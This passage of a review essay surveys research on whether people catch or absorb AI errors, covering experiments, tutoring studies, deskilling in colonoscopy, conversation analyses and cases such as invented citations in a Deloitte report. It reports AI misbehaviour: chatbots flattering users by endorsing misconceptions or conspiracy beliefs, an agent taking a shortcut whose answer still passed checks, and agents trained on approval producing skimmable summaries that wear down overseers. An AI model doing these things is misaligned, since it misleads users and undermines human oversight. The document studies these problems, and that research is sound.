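Vicente and Matute suggest that participants may have needed time to start looking carefully again, or may have learned a new rule from the labels. The results for the evenly split samples fit the second explanation better. But the unassisted phase came straight after the assisted one, so the experiments can't show whether the error would have lasted until the next day.

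Prior use of the AI raised the error rate by 13 percentage points in the second experiment and 26 in the third, far below the 80% chance of a repeated error (*c*) in the toy model's example. However, these participants had learned the correct rule from another source and could see the evidence, advantages that someone who learned a drug's dose only from an AI would lack.

In *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition*, Vicente and Matute (2026) used the same task to test warnings. The first experiment had 175 students. Those who received no accuracy figure made the AI's error on 29% of the relevant samples with its help and on 19% afterwards. Those who read that 20% of its recommendations were wrong made the error on 13% with its help and 7% afterwards, but the later difference between the groups was not significant.

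The group without an accuracy figure estimated that the AI was wrong 22% of the time. This was the closest any group came to the true rate of 17%, yet this group copied the most errors. People can have a good idea of how often an AI is wrong and still not know which outputs to doubt.

In a second experiment, with 198 participants, a general warning that AI can be biased and make mistakes reduced the error rate after the AI was removed from about 28% to 14%. In a third experiment, people given this warning still made more errors than people who had never used the AI. In the first two experiments, the warnings had no clear effect on how people sorted the evenly split samples.

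An AI can also shift people's judgement gradually. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2024), 50 people saw groups of 12 faces for half a second each and judged whether each group looked more sad or more happy on average. Half of the groups were more sad, but participants chose "more sad" 53% of the time. A neural network trained on their answers chose it 65% of the time.

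New participants then judged groups of faces. For each group, they gave their own answer, saw this network's answer, and could then change theirs. Before they saw any of the network's answers, they chose "more sad" 49.9% of the time. That share rose to 50.7% of their initial answers in the first block with the network and 61.4% in the last. It did not drift this way among other participants, who saw people's answers instead.

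People gave each first answer before seeing the network's answer about the same faces, so the drift must have come from earlier trials. Because the network remained available throughout, this experiment shows that people learned its bias but not that they would keep it without the network. Glickman and Sharot also report that people's judgements improved when they worked with an accurate AI.

Together, these experiments give good evidence that people absorb an AI's systematic errors in simple visual tasks within one session. They do not directly show that professionals absorb false facts from AI in the same way and keep them for months. The experiments with false facts in stories make that inference more plausible, because readers later repeated errors even when they had known the correct facts.

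Vicente and Matute cite a case report by Kwong and colleagues about clinicians whose decisions changed after they repeatedly saw an AI model's predictions. Kwong and colleagues believe the clinicians had intuitively picked up the model's criteria. But a case report has no comparison group, and absorbing a good model's criteria could improve a clinician's decisions.

AI can also influence opinions. Requarth describes an experiment in which participants used biased autocomplete suggestions while writing essays on contentious subjects, such as the death penalty. Their attitudes moved towards the AI's position, usually without their noticing, and warning them beforehand or debriefing them afterwards made no difference. Warnings may have worked better in the cell-sorting task because participants could compare each label with the cells.

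### Learners who miss mistakes in their lessons

Absorbing errors would matter less if learners usually noticed them. In *Can Learners Navigate Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots?*, Li, Song and colleagues (2025) tested whether they do by planting errors in a chatbot that taught introductory statistics. The 177 learners also had an online textbook and could search the internet. They could report problems using a button under each answer, and received a small bonus for doing so.

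Learners who encountered chatbot errors had only about a 15% chance of reporting one, according to Stevens News' *Can Generative Chatbots that Err be Trusted Teachers?* (2025). They got 25–30% of the practice problems right, compared with 60–66% for a group whose chatbot made no errors. Both groups had the chatbot while they worked, so this difference doesn't show what they remembered later. The study was also quasi-experimental, so other differences between the groups may have contributed to the gap.

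Some learners saw no reason to look up an answer if it didn't conflict with anything they knew. Li told Stevens News that this approach may not work for people with little or incorrect prior knowledge. Learners who trusted the chatbot less reported its errors more often, and learners who knew less about statistics had larger drops in performance.

These learners had little knowledge to check the chatbot against, so their low catch rate mostly reflects a low *k* in the toy model. They could have verified its answers but often saw no need to. A follow-up, *Supporting Learners' Use of Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2026), found that shorter answers helped learners detect errors that involved faulty logic. This suggests that the amount of text was part of the problem.

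A larger trial shows how the difficulty of a subject affects checking. In *Learning behavior accounts for background-related advantage in AI-assisted education*, Yi, Xie and colleagues (2026) taught 318 university students either Python or game theory in sessions of up to about two hours. Two-thirds could use OpenAI's GPT-4o until the final exam. GPT-4o made almost no mistakes on the Python assignment but often failed on medium and hard game theory problems.

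Of the 158 game theory students with access to GPT-4o, only 24 (15%) were classed as error-correctors, meaning that they identified and fixed the model's mistakes. Students corrected its wrong answers much more often on easy problems than on medium or hard ones. Even on easy problems, most corrections matched a later, correct answer from GPT-4o. Students almost never corrected a wrong answer to a hard problem on their own.

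Students were also less likely to adopt GPT-4o's correct answers on medium and hard problems than on easy ones. So as the problems got harder, students caught fewer errors and rejected more correct answers. Greater trust in AI would explain why they caught fewer errors, but it would also have made them reject fewer correct answers. The simplest explanation is that they could no longer tell which answers were right.

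Students with more prior knowledge were more likely to attempt problems first, or to question or correct GPT-4o's answers. Students who did so also scored higher on the exam. Since students chose how to use GPT-4o, this doesn't prove that questioning its answers raised their scores. Yi and colleagues also found that newer models did better on the harder game theory problems, so students in the same course today would meet fewer errors.

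AI can also reinforce learners' existing mistakes. Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues (2025), in *Invisible Saboteurs*, studied *sycophancy*, the tendency of AI models to agree with users too readily. They gave 24 students two faulty machine-learning programs to repair, with a different chatbot to help with each program. One chatbot endorsed the student's misconceptions, and the other corrected them.

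Students corrected fewer of their misconceptions with the agreeable chatbot, as measured by quizzes before and after the task. They also repaired the programs less successfully and relied on unhelpful advice in 47% of interactions, compared with 3% for the other chatbot. Yet they rated the two chatbots equally helpful and reliable, and 71% noticed no difference between them.

Bo and colleagues deliberately made one chatbot agreeable, so the size of the effect doesn't apply to ordinary chatbots. But a milder version can happen by accident. In *Who's the Leader?* (Bo, Zhuang and colleagues, 2025), a study of eight novices using ChatGPT, one novice asked for code to standardise the data, which the program didn't need. ChatGPT supplied it, so the learner got their own mistake back as an answer from an apparently knowledgeable source.

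If this makes the learner more confident in the mistake, a later implausibility check is even less likely to expose it. The learner and the AI still share the error, even though the learner's belief did not come from the AI.

Learners notice some mistakes but may not infer much from them. In *Can a Robot Really Care About Me?* (2026), computer science students usually explained away or played down tutors' mistakes, especially if the tutor acknowledged and corrected them. One student thought the AI tutor had forgotten the right answer and called the mistake "expected". Students reacted similarly to mistakes by human tutors, so this leniency doesn't seem to be specific to AI.

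One result suggests that errors in teaching may sometimes do little damage. *When LLMs Hallucinate* reports an experiment in which none, half or all of a mathematics tutor's feedback contained errors. Learners improved significantly from the first test to the second both when all the feedback was accurate and when all of it was faulty. The two tests used the same questions, so some of the improvement may have come from practice. Feedback that contains a mistake can also still point a learner towards the right answer.

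There is good evidence that novices miss many of an AI teacher's errors. The evidence is weaker for experts learning something new in their own field, since their existing knowledge could expose some of the mistakes.

### Learning less from a helpful AI

If people learn less when AI does the work for them, even a perfectly accurate AI could weaken their ability to check AI output. In the toy model, false beliefs increase the proportion of errors that an overseer shares with the AI, while missing knowledge reduces *k*. As AI systems become more accurate, people have fewer false beliefs to absorb from them, but may also do less of the work through which they would have learned.

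Bastani and colleagues (2025) ran an experiment on how practising mathematics with a chatbot affects learning, with nearly 1,000 high-school students in Turkey. Students who used an unrestricted chatbot solved 48% more practice problems than students with only their textbook and notes, but scored 17% lower than that group on a later exam without the chatbot. Students whose chatbot gave hints instead of answers did about as well on the exam as those who had practised without AI.

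According to The Hechinger Report, students often asked the unrestricted chatbot for the answer, and it solved only about half of the problems correctly. Their lower exam scores could therefore reflect errors learned from the chatbot as well as lost practice. To separate these two causes, researchers would need to compare students' wrong exam answers with the chatbot's mistakes.

As a rough illustration, suppose the 17% fall in exam scores meant 17% fewer relevant beliefs. An overseer whose beliefs are all independent would then catch 50% of errors instead of 60%, even if none of those beliefs were false.

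Shen and Tamkin (2026) found a similar loss of learning in programming. They asked 52 programmers to learn an unfamiliar Python library, some with an AI assistant and some without. On a quiz afterwards, the AI group averaged 50% and the others 67%, with the largest gap on debugging questions. Debugging is closer to oversight than solving equations is, because it requires people to recognise that something is wrong. But the quiz came soon after a short session, and it did not cover errors that the assistant had taught them.

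Help from AI doesn't always reduce learning. In *Verification Learning Theory*, Trattner (2026) cites an experiment by Wiles and colleagues in which management consultants did data-science tasks better with GPT-4. Afterwards, without it, they knew about as much as consultants who had used ordinary online resources.

How much people learn may depend more on what the AI shows them than on whether they use it. Trattner also describes three experiments by Gajos and Mamykina in which people judged the nutrients in meals. People learned from an AI's explanations when it gave no recommendation. When they decided first and then saw a recommendation with an explanation, they learned no more than from being told whether they were right. In the fact-checking experiments at Google DeepMind, showing people evidence without a verdict also helped at first.

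Trattner's theory attempts to explain these results by how often people check. It covers people who judge claims with an AI's help and then receive a correct explanation from another source. A person starts with a stated reliability ρ₀, the share of the AI's verdicts they expect to be right, and updates it as they see more verdicts:

perceived reliability = (κρ₀ + *m*) / (κ + *n*).

Here *n* is the number of verdicts seen so far, *m* is the number that were right, and κ is the number of verdicts that would carry as much weight as the original statement. Suppose a person reads that an AI is right 80% of the time, and κ is 10. If the first 40 verdicts are all correct, they will think the AI is right 96% of the time (48/50), and the original statement will have almost no effect.

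People check less when an AI is always right than when they know it is fallible. Each check strengthens their memory of the relevant rule, even if they get the answer wrong, while reading an explanation without checking adds much less. The theory therefore predicts that people may learn less about judging claims from the AI that is always right. This difference should disappear if the task forces everyone to check.

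Trattner proposes experiments to test these predictions, but so far has only simulated them. In the theory, learners always receive a correct, independent explanation. This leaves out an important part of the problem for overseers, because someone who learns from an AI without such an explanation could practise the wrong rule.

Some evidence suggests that people develop shallower knowledge from AI summaries than from ordinary web search, even when the facts are right (Melumad and Yun, 2025). In *Easy Come, Easy Go?* (2024), university students studied with several tools over three days. AI chatbots supported active learning about as well as traditional sources, but books produced better long-term retention.

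Shallow knowledge could weaken an implausibility check. In the example of Gil the doctor, the listener notices a problem only because they know how long medical training takes. Someone who remembers a conclusion but few related facts has fewer chances to notice a contradiction. Neither of these studies tested whether people with shallower knowledge catch fewer errors.

Most of these experiments also show people failing to gain knowledge rather than losing it. The Turkish students were practising material they had not mastered, and the programmers had never used the library. A study by Rani and colleagues (2026) comes closer to measuring a loss. Participants judged whether claims were true, sometimes in conversation with a chatbot. The chatbot raised their accuracy by about 21 percentage points during the conversations, according to MIT Media Lab. But their unaided accuracy on new claims fell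 over the four weeks of the study, Trattner reports.

The study had no comparison group, so boredom or harder claims might explain the decline. The evidence that people lose existing skills is therefore weaker than the evidence that they fail to gain new ones. Studies of practising clinicians provide further evidence on skill loss.

### Tutors that improve learning

A well-designed AI tutor can increase people's knowledge, which should help them catch errors. Asher, Cao and Carvalho (2026), in *Turning Errors into Successes*, taught 400 adults to write equations for problems such as fencing a yard with a gate. After each attempt, one group saw only the correct equation, another also read a general explanation, and a third also received an AI-written explanation of their own mistake. A fourth group talked with an AI tutor that withheld the answer and asked guiding questions.

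People with the questioning tutor corrected 64% of their mistakes during the conversations. On later questions similar to those they had practised, they scored 0.24 standard deviations higher than people who received either type of explanation. Asher and colleagues had predicted no benefit. The tutoring took nearly twice as long, but participants found it more interesting and less frustrating. The personalised explanations showed no benefit over the general one.

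The result fits the idea that people learn more when they have to do part of the work. However, the final test came in the same session, and the comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from the extra time.

Asher and colleagues describe a two-year randomised trial in which Oreopoulos and Low tested Khanmigo, Khan Academy's AI tutor, in 18 middle schools. Test scores rose by 0.06–0.08 standard deviations a year, roughly the same gain as from Khan Academy practice without generative AI. The median student used the tutor in only 17% of the sessions in which they made mistakes.

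*AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025) reports better results from British classrooms. Students worked under human supervision with LearnLM, a Google model designed for teaching. After making a mistake, 95.4% of students with the AI tutor resolved their misconception, compared with 94.9% with a human tutor and 86.8% with a pre-written hint. Five of LearnLM's 3,617 draft messages (0.1%) contained a factual error.

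A tutor this accurate teaches learners very few false beliefs. Learners who would otherwise have learned little about the subject are in the addition case, so they should become better at checking.

Both successful tutors also had safeguards that an overseer may lack when asking a chatbot about an unfamiliar subject. Human tutors supervised LearnLM, and the researchers gave the fencing tutor the correct equation for every problem. People had therefore checked much of what the students learned against an independent standard. The same design would protect learners less if the tutor were given wrong answers.

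## Records and surveys of people at work

In an experiment, researchers choose the task and know which of the AI's outputs are wrong. Records and surveys cover more people, doing work that matters to them, but usually nobody knows which outputs were wrong. So they can show how often people question an AI, but not what share of its errors people catch.

### How often users question an AI

Anthropic's *The AI Fluency Index* (2026) analyses 9,830 conversations, each with several exchanges, that people had with the company's Claude models during one week in January 2026. A Claude model classified each conversation for 11 user behaviours, such as checking a fact or asking Claude to explain its reasoning. About one conversation in eight produced an artefact, such as a document, an app or code.

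| User's behaviour | Difference when the conversation produced an artefact (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Clarified the goal | +14.7 |
| Specified a format | +14.5 |
| Gave examples | +13.4 |
| Questioned Claude's reasoning | −3.1 |
| Checked facts | −3.7 |
| Identified missing context | −5.2 |

When users wanted Claude to produce an artefact, they gave it more instructions but questioned the result less. They may have trusted work that looked finished. But artefacts such as screen designs also contain fewer facts to check, and users may have tested an app or shown a draft to a colleague without telling Claude.

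Implausibility checks are especially hard to see in logs because they happen in the user's head. Anthropic acknowledges that users may compare Claude's claims with their own knowledge without typing anything. Someone who notices a wrong dose and deletes the sentence leaves no trace in the conversation, so users may often notice errors even if they rarely question Claude's claims.

Users who built on earlier exchanges to refine their work were 5.6 times as likely to question Claude's reasoning as those who did not. The comparison may be partly circular, since questioning an answer is one way to refine it.

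### What people say they do

Anthropic's *How people check Claude's work* (September 2026) draws on interviews in which an AI asked 129 people on the company's courses about recent work they had done with Claude. Of these people, 51% described checking its output against something external, such as a source document, a test, another person or a second AI. Ten accounts involved a second AI, which is a weaker check than the others if the two models make the same mistakes.

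Sixty-two participants named something that made checking difficult. The most common answer was a lack of expertise, although Anthropic had expected a lack of time. One person watched gardening videos to learn enough to judge Claude's gardening advice. Watching videos can build independent knowledge, provided that they don't come from AI.

Participants described 18 occasions when they had missed an error, and half of those who described one said they had changed how they worked. Some now ask Claude to quote its source before it makes a recommendation. But people can only describe misses they later discovered. These participants had also volunteered for both a course on AI and an interview about it, so they probably check more than most users.

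Lee and colleagues (2025) surveyed 319 knowledge workers, who described 936 tasks they had done with generative AI. Workers who were more confident in the AI reported less critical thinking, and those who were more confident in their own abilities reported more. The first result could reflect automation bias, or workers could be sensibly checking less on tasks that AI does well. The survey can't distinguish these explanations because it didn't measure whether the outputs were correct.

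People may also report what they intend to do instead of what they do. Most of the doctors who reviewed AI-drafted replies to patients believed the drafts were safe, although almost all of them had missed serious errors.

### Checking an agent's work in a laboratory

Observers can see some checks that logs and surveys miss. Passi and Singh's *The Oversight Fallacy* (2026) describes their fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory that tests *AI agents*, systems that plan and carry out tasks in several steps. In one test, an agent had to use video data to classify a fruit fly's leg at each moment as planted on the ground or swinging through the air.

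Before looking at the classifications, the lead researcher plotted the positions of the fly's left and right front legs. A walking fly alternates its legs, so one line should rise as the other falls. If it doesn't, something has already gone wrong. This is a good implausibility check because it takes seconds and relies on knowledge of flies that the researcher did not get from the agent.

The same check can miss a small error. The programming language Python numbers items from zero, while MATLAB numbers them from one. An agent that moves data between the two without adjusting the numbering can attach every label to the wrong video frame. The code runs, the legs still alternate and the plot looks normal. Knowing how flies walk doesn't help catch the error, because a one-frame shift is too small to make the movement look wrong.

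In another test, the agent had to calculate each fly's average speed with a light on and off, then average the results across flies. Instead, it used one fly to represent the whole group. That fly's speed was close to the average, so the answer fell within the accepted range. The team found the mistake only by reviewing how the agent had done the calculation. Neither an implausibility check nor a comparison with the correct answer would have exposed it, and the same shortcut could give a badly wrong answer on the next set of flies.

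Reviewing every step takes time, though. Passi and Singh cite a test in which a system of five agents answered a question about the birthplaces of US presidents. The agents exchanged 90 messages, totalling 7,230 words. Reading them all might take an overseer longer than looking up the birthplaces.

Software developers face a similar problem. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 developers who used coding agents at work. They found that the developers aimed for efficient rather than perfect oversight, and sometimes treated passed tests as a guarantee that the code was correct. But a test only covers what its author thought of. If the agent also wrote the tests, one misunderstanding could affect both the tests and the code.

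Twelve of the 17 developers worked at Microsoft, the authors' own company, and the laboratory fieldwork describes individual cases. These studies show how checks can fail in practice, but not how often they do.

### Conversations that distort beliefs

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for signs that people acquire false beliefs from AI. They used Claude models to classify 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025. In 0.076% of them, or about 1,100 conversations, Claude's replies had severe potential to distort the user's view of reality, for example by confirming a delusion or presenting fabricated information as fact. In 0.048%, or about 700, the user showed signs of having adopted a distorted belief.

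When Claude risked distorting a user's beliefs, it usually did so by agreeing with something the user already believed. In some conversations, it told users they were right that relatives or government agencies were conspiring against them. The AI then shared an error that began with the user, as in the experiment where a chatbot endorsed students' misconceptions. Claude less often invented false information. In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential for distortion received more approval than average.

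These rates are low, but Sharma and colleagues believe the true rate of distorted beliefs is higher, since many users never return to say they acted on bad advice. The method is also poorly suited to ordinary factual errors. A user who accepts a wrong date or dose usually shows no sign of it in the conversation. If the Claude model that classified the conversation had learned the same error, it would probably have marked the answer as accurate. More than 95% of the classifier's ratings were within one level of human ratings on a four-level scale, but the human raters may have missed the same errors.

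### How much reference text comes from AI

An overseer's knowledge may come from AI even if they never use a chatbot, because many of the pages they read now contain AI-written text. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) estimates that AI had written or edited text on about one in four crawlable web pages by August 2026 (95% credible interval 22.9–24.4%). The share is growing faster each year.

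The researchers used a detector called Pangram and a statistical model that corrects for the pages Pangram wrongly flags or misses. Without this correction, the figure is substantially higher for the years before commercial language models, when there was little AI text.

The share is probably higher among new pages. *DeGenTWeb* (2026) cites an analysis by the marketing company Ahrefs, which found AI content in 74% of 900,000 new pages in 2025. That figure includes pages with only some AI text.

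*Machines in the Crowd?* (2025) cites an estimate, based on the detector GPTZero, that AI may have written over 5% of newly created English Wikipedia articles. The estimate doesn't cover AI text that editors add to existing articles, which most readers are more likely to see than new ones.

Estimates for scientific papers vary by field and method. *LLM-Generated or Human-Written?* (2026) gives the figures below for computer science papers on the preprint server arXiv, and *Rising Prevalence of Detected AI-Generated Text in Medical Literature* (2026) gives the figure for the medical journal JAMA Network Open. The last row is from an overview of earlier estimates in *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing* (2026).

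| Papers | Share flagged by a detector | Statistical estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Computer science reviews, 2025 | 43.3% | 28.2% |
| Other computer science papers, 2025 | 23.3% | 18.9% |
| JAMA Network Open articles, March 2025 | 11.2% | – |
| Papers from Elsevier, MDPI, Frontiers and PLoS, 2025 | – | 57% |

The higher rate for reviews matters because people often rely on reviews to learn about a field or check a claim outside their own speciality.

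Detectors make both kinds of error. In the JAMA Network Open study, the detector flagged up to 2.2% of articles a month before generative AI became popular, and these were probably false alarms. It flagged only 40% of the articles whose authors disclosed using AI. If researchers know both rates, they can correct a raw figure:

true share = (share flagged − false-alarm rate) / (catch rate − false-alarm rate).

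With a false-alarm rate of 1% and a catch rate of 40%, the 11.2% becomes (11.2 − 1) / (40 − 1), or about 26%. But authors who disclosed AI use may have asked it only to fix their grammar. The detector could catch a much higher share of the articles that AI largely wrote, and their true share would then be closer to 11%.

A paper can contain AI-written sentences without containing any AI-derived claims. The overview lists a 2024 survey of 5,229 researchers, in which 28% reported using AI to edit a paper but only 8% reported using it to write a first draft. An author can also learn a false claim from a chatbot and repeat it in their own words, which no tool for detecting AI writing would detect. The share of AI-written text is therefore only a rough guide to how much of what people read is independent of AI. Invented references are easier to trace to AI, and *LLM hallucinations in the wild*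 (2026) estimates that four large collections of papers gained about 147,000 of them in 2025.

### Searches that return the AI's own claim

Suppose an AI model consistently gives the same wrong dose for an uncommon drug. The owner of a health website asks the model for an article about the drug and publishes it. A pharmacist later asks the same model for a leaflet about the drug, doubts the dose and searches for it online. The pharmacist finds the article, which gives the same dose, and approves the leaflet.

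The pharmacist was right to check the claim against an outside source, but the source was not independent. Searching for the AI's exact wording makes finding such a source more likely, because search engines favour pages that match the query. An AI-written summary at the top of the search results may also draw on the same article.

In the toy model, if AI wrote a quarter of the pages on a subject and each of those pages has an 80% chance of repeating the error, a page chosen at random has a 20% chance of repeating it. If AI wrote nine-tenths of the pages, as might happen with an obscure subject, the chance rises to 72%. Reading a second page helps less than it seems to, since two pages written by the same AI model probably contain the same mistake.

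The risk is lower for well-known facts. People tend to visit established sites, so the share of AI text among all pages may be a poor measure of how much of it they read. A pharmacist who opens a professionally edited drug reference is much safer than one who trusts the first search result. The freelancers who researched questions on law and surgery without using generative AI could still have read AI-written pages, which is another possible reason their research often failed to expose GPT-4's errors.

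### Paid raters who use AI

Developers and researchers pay people to judge or write text, and use the results to train and test AI models. Some of these workers save time by asking an AI. Veselovsky, Ribeiro and West (2023) asked workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to summarise medical abstracts. Using keystroke records and a classifier trained to recognise AI-written summaries, they estimated that 33–46% of the workers had used a language model.

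That experiment was small and is now old. Copying and pasting saves much more time on a summary than on a yes-or-no judgement, so AI use may be less common among people who only rate outputs. But AI tools have become much more common since 2023, and a rater who reads an AI's opinion before clicking a button may leave no text for a classifier to check.

If even a third of raters copied the verdict of the model they were judging, a group that would otherwise catch 60% of the model's errors would catch only 40%. Training on those ratings would then partly reward the model for matching its own verdicts.

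### Colonoscopies before and after AI

Doctors who look for growths in the bowel provide some of the best evidence on whether professionals lose a skill after using AI. During a colonoscopy, an endoscopist searches for *adenomas*, growths that can develop into cancer. Some clinics use AI that marks suspected growths on the screen. To catch one that the AI has missed, the endoscopist has to find it unaided, so oversight depends partly on unaided detection.

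Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied 19 experienced endoscopists at four Polish centres that introduced this kind of AI. Sánchez reports that the endoscopists found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 colonoscopies in the three months before the AI arrived, and in 22.4% of the 648 they performed without AI in the three months after. The fall of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5) remained significant after the researchers adjusted for other factors.

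Other changes at the clinics could explain some or all of this fall. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London notes that the number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382, so the doctors may have been more tired or hurried. Osmani also doubts that someone with 27 years of experience could lose a skill in three months, and suggests that the doctors may have changed their habits instead. Allan Tucker of Brunel University of London notes that the endoscopy department underwent major changes during the study.

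The endoscopists found adenomas in 25.3% of the colonoscopies they performed with AI, according to The ASCO Post's *Routine AI Assistance May Lead to Loss of Skills in Endoscopists*. This is lower than the 28.4% they had achieved without it. Randomised trials have found that AI increases detection, so the drop suggests that something else also changed. Either the endoscopists lost more skill than the AI made up for, or the later colonoscopies differed, perhaps in their patients or workload.

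Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each worked without AI, then with it, and then without it again. The researchers counted the colonoscopies in which the endoscopist found a polyp of 5 millimetres or more.

| Endoscopists | Before AI | With AI | After researchers removed AI |
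|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group was significantly worse after using AI than before, but the trial could have missed a moderate loss. For experienced endoscopists, the confidence interval extends to a fall of about 5 percentage points, nearly as large as the one in Poland. The inexperienced endoscopists were still learning, so their extra practice could have hidden a loss. The trial also excluded polyps smaller than 5 millimetres, and a randomised trial that Sánchez reviews found much of AI's benefit in very small adenomas. The Norwegian results would not show whether endoscopists had become worse at finding these.

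Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the two studies may both be right. The Polish endoscopists were still using AI in some colonoscopies when researchers measured their performance in others, whereas the Norwegian endoscopists had stopped using it. People might search less carefully while they are used to having help and then recover, which would mean that they still had the skill but didn't use it.

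A third study doesn't fit this explanation well. Okumura, Kudo and colleagues (2025), in *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, studied one centre that had AI in half of its endoscopy rooms for three years, so colonoscopies with and without AI took place over the same period, as in Poland. Unaided detection did not decline. Endoscopists who had been good at finding adenomas before the centre installed AI still had a high detection rate without it, and the others showed no significant change. Three years of practice could have offset a loss here too.

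The Polish result is therefore a reason for concern but not good evidence that AI caused lasting damage. All three studies are also about visual search, so they can't show whether people who learn facts from AI become worse at noticing false ones.

### Whether overseeing agents weakens the overseer

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that current AI agents wear down the abilities people need to oversee them. In their words, "oversight degrades the overseer". They build on Lisanne Bainbridge's "irony of automation" from 1983. The more a machine does, the less its operators practise the work, and the less prepared they are when they have to intervene. The argument for AI agents goes roughly as follows:

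1. An agent produces plans, messages and actions faster than a person can read them, and keeps asking for approval. The person gets tired and approves without looking closely.
2. The person no longer does the underlying work, so their skills and their sense of what is happening decline. Beginners may never acquire the skills at all.
3. Developers use approvals as a sign of success when they train or evaluate agents. Agents then learn to produce confident, easily skimmed summaries that tired overseers approve.
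4. Such summaries make careful oversight harder, and the cycle repeats.

The third step resembles Bowkis and colleagues' argument that training on approval leaves in place the errors reviewers don't notice, except that here the reviewers also get worse over time.

The evidence is stronger for some steps than for others. Many experiments support the first step by showing that people accept wrong outputs they could have caught. For the second, Mitchell and colleagues rely partly on people's own accounts and on early evidence of reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with AI. Neither measures how well people catch errors after months of supervising agents. The third and fourth steps are plausible predictions, which Mitchell and colleagues present as a potential feedback loop.

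They reply to several objections. One is that people will adapt to agents, as they adapted to search engines. They answer that a search engine returns pages for the user to evaluate, while an agent acts and needs supervision as it works, and that agents are changing too quickly for people to keep up. Another is that better explanations will solve the problem. They agree that better tools would help, but argue that explanations can be wrong or encourage misplaced trust, and that no interface can fix a workload that exhausts overseers. A third is that better-aligned agents will need less oversight. They answer that training on human preferences can't be relied on to produce such agents if people prefer fluent, agreeable outputs that discourage checking.

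The Norwegian colonoscopy trial is some evidence against a strong version of their position, in which any long use of AI erodes skill. But an endoscopist with an AI detector still performs the whole procedure, while someone who supervises a coding agent may stop writing code altogether. The evidence against the position would be stronger if people who had supervised agents for a year could still do the work unaided as well as similar people who had kept doing it themselves, and caught as many of the agents' errors.

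Employers could collect some of this evidence by regularly planting errors in agents' output, which Mitchell and colleagues recommend for monitoring overseers. They also suggest tracking how often overseers disagree with an agent, but disagreement falls both when overseers stop paying attention and when the agent improves. Planted errors of constant difficulty would show which had happened. If overseers caught fewer of these errors during long shifts but recovered after a break, the main problem would be fatigue. If their catch rate stayed low after a break, and they also did worse at the work itself, they would probably have lost some of the skill.

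## Errors that looked wrong and errors that did not

Experiments and workplace records rarely show what a particular person knew when they noticed an AI's error, but reports of individual cases sometimes do. Six cases from 2024 to 2026 are documented well enough to work this out, at least in part. In three, someone noticed an error because it clashed with what they knew. In the other three, people let the error through even though they had the relevant knowledge or could easily have looked it up.

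### A book that a specialist had never heard of

In 2025 the Australian government published a 237-page report by the consulting firm Deloitte on automated penalties in the welfare system. The report cited a book called "The Rule of Law and Administrative Justice in the Welfare State" on five pages and attributed it to Lisa Burton Crawford, a law professor at the University of Sydney, who never wrote such a book.

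Chris Rudge, who researches health and welfare law at the same university, noticed the citation as he read. He knew at once that the book was "either hallucinated by AI or the world's best kept secret" (Paoli, *Deloitte was caught using AI in $290,000 report*, 2025). "I would've studied that book if it existed," he says (*How One Academic Unraveled Deloitte's AI Errors*, Australian Financial Review, 2025).

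Not recognising a book is good evidence that it is invented only for someone who would expect to have heard of it if it were real. Suppose that one reference in 100 is invented, and that a specialist has heard of 95% of the real books on their subject. If the specialist doesn't recognise a book, the chance that it is invented rises from 1% to about 17%, which is enough to justify looking it up. For a general lawyer who has heard of only 5% of those books, the chance stays at about 1%.

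Most readers would have found the citation of the invented book unremarkable, because Crawford had written a real book on the rule of law and the Australian constitution, and blog posts with similar titles. These details come from a journalist's enquiry that the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations later released. Crawford confirmed that neither this book nor a second one cited in the report existed, which settled the doubt that an implausibility check had raised.

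In a letter released by Australia's Department of Finance, Deloitte explained that its staff had used AI tools to complete and format citations at the end of the project. The staff reviewed the results and corrected some errors but missed others, although their training had stressed comparing AI outputs with the source materials.

### A physicist questions a detector design

*Considerations for an Integrated Detector Design at FCC-ee* (Young, 2026) records a physicist's long conversation with Anthropic's Claude about detectors for a proposed particle collider near Geneva. Young, who works at the SLAC laboratory in California, objected to many of Claude's proposals, and two of the objections exposed clear errors.

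One error concerned a drift chamber, a gas-filled vessel strung with wires. A charged particle passing through it knocks clusters of electrons out of the gas, and the electrons drift to the nearest wire. Counting the clusters helps to identify the particle. Clusters from both sides of a wire reach it during the same period, so signals arrive twice as often as a simple estimate suggests, and the electronics have to be faster. Claude had overlooked this factor of two, and Young reports having to take "decisive action" to get Claude to change its position.

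The other error was a circular argument about the instrument that measures how often particles collide. This instrument counts electrons and positrons that scatter at small angles. The count depends on two things:

count ∝ luminosity × acceptance,

where luminosity measures the rate of collisions and acceptance reflects the range of angles the instrument covers. Claude proposed using the same counts to monitor whether the acceptance had changed. Young asked how that could work, since a 1% rise in the count could come from a change in either. The solution was to track the instrument's position with separate sensors. An overseer who checks an AI's claim against beliefs learned from the same AI has a similar problem.

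Young attributes several of the corrections to experience of building, running and debugging detectors, much of which physicists never publish. This knowledge is likely to be independent of AI, since a model can't learn from text that nobody wrote. But someone without that experience who understood what the instrument counted could have found the circular argument by careful reasoning.

Claude rarely defended its position when Young challenged it, so its agreement is weak evidence that any one objection was right. Young notes that issues the physicist did not raise went unexamined. The conversation therefore shows that an expert can catch some errors in a design, but not how many others the design contained.

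### Measurements that drifted

In *Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* (Luthra, Pandolfi and colleagues, 2026), one scientist directed a team of AI agents that ran X-ray measurements at Brookhaven National Laboratory. One sample was a film of tiny rods that lay flat in layers in some places and stood upright in a hexagonal pattern in others. The agents set up software that used earlier results to choose where to measure next.

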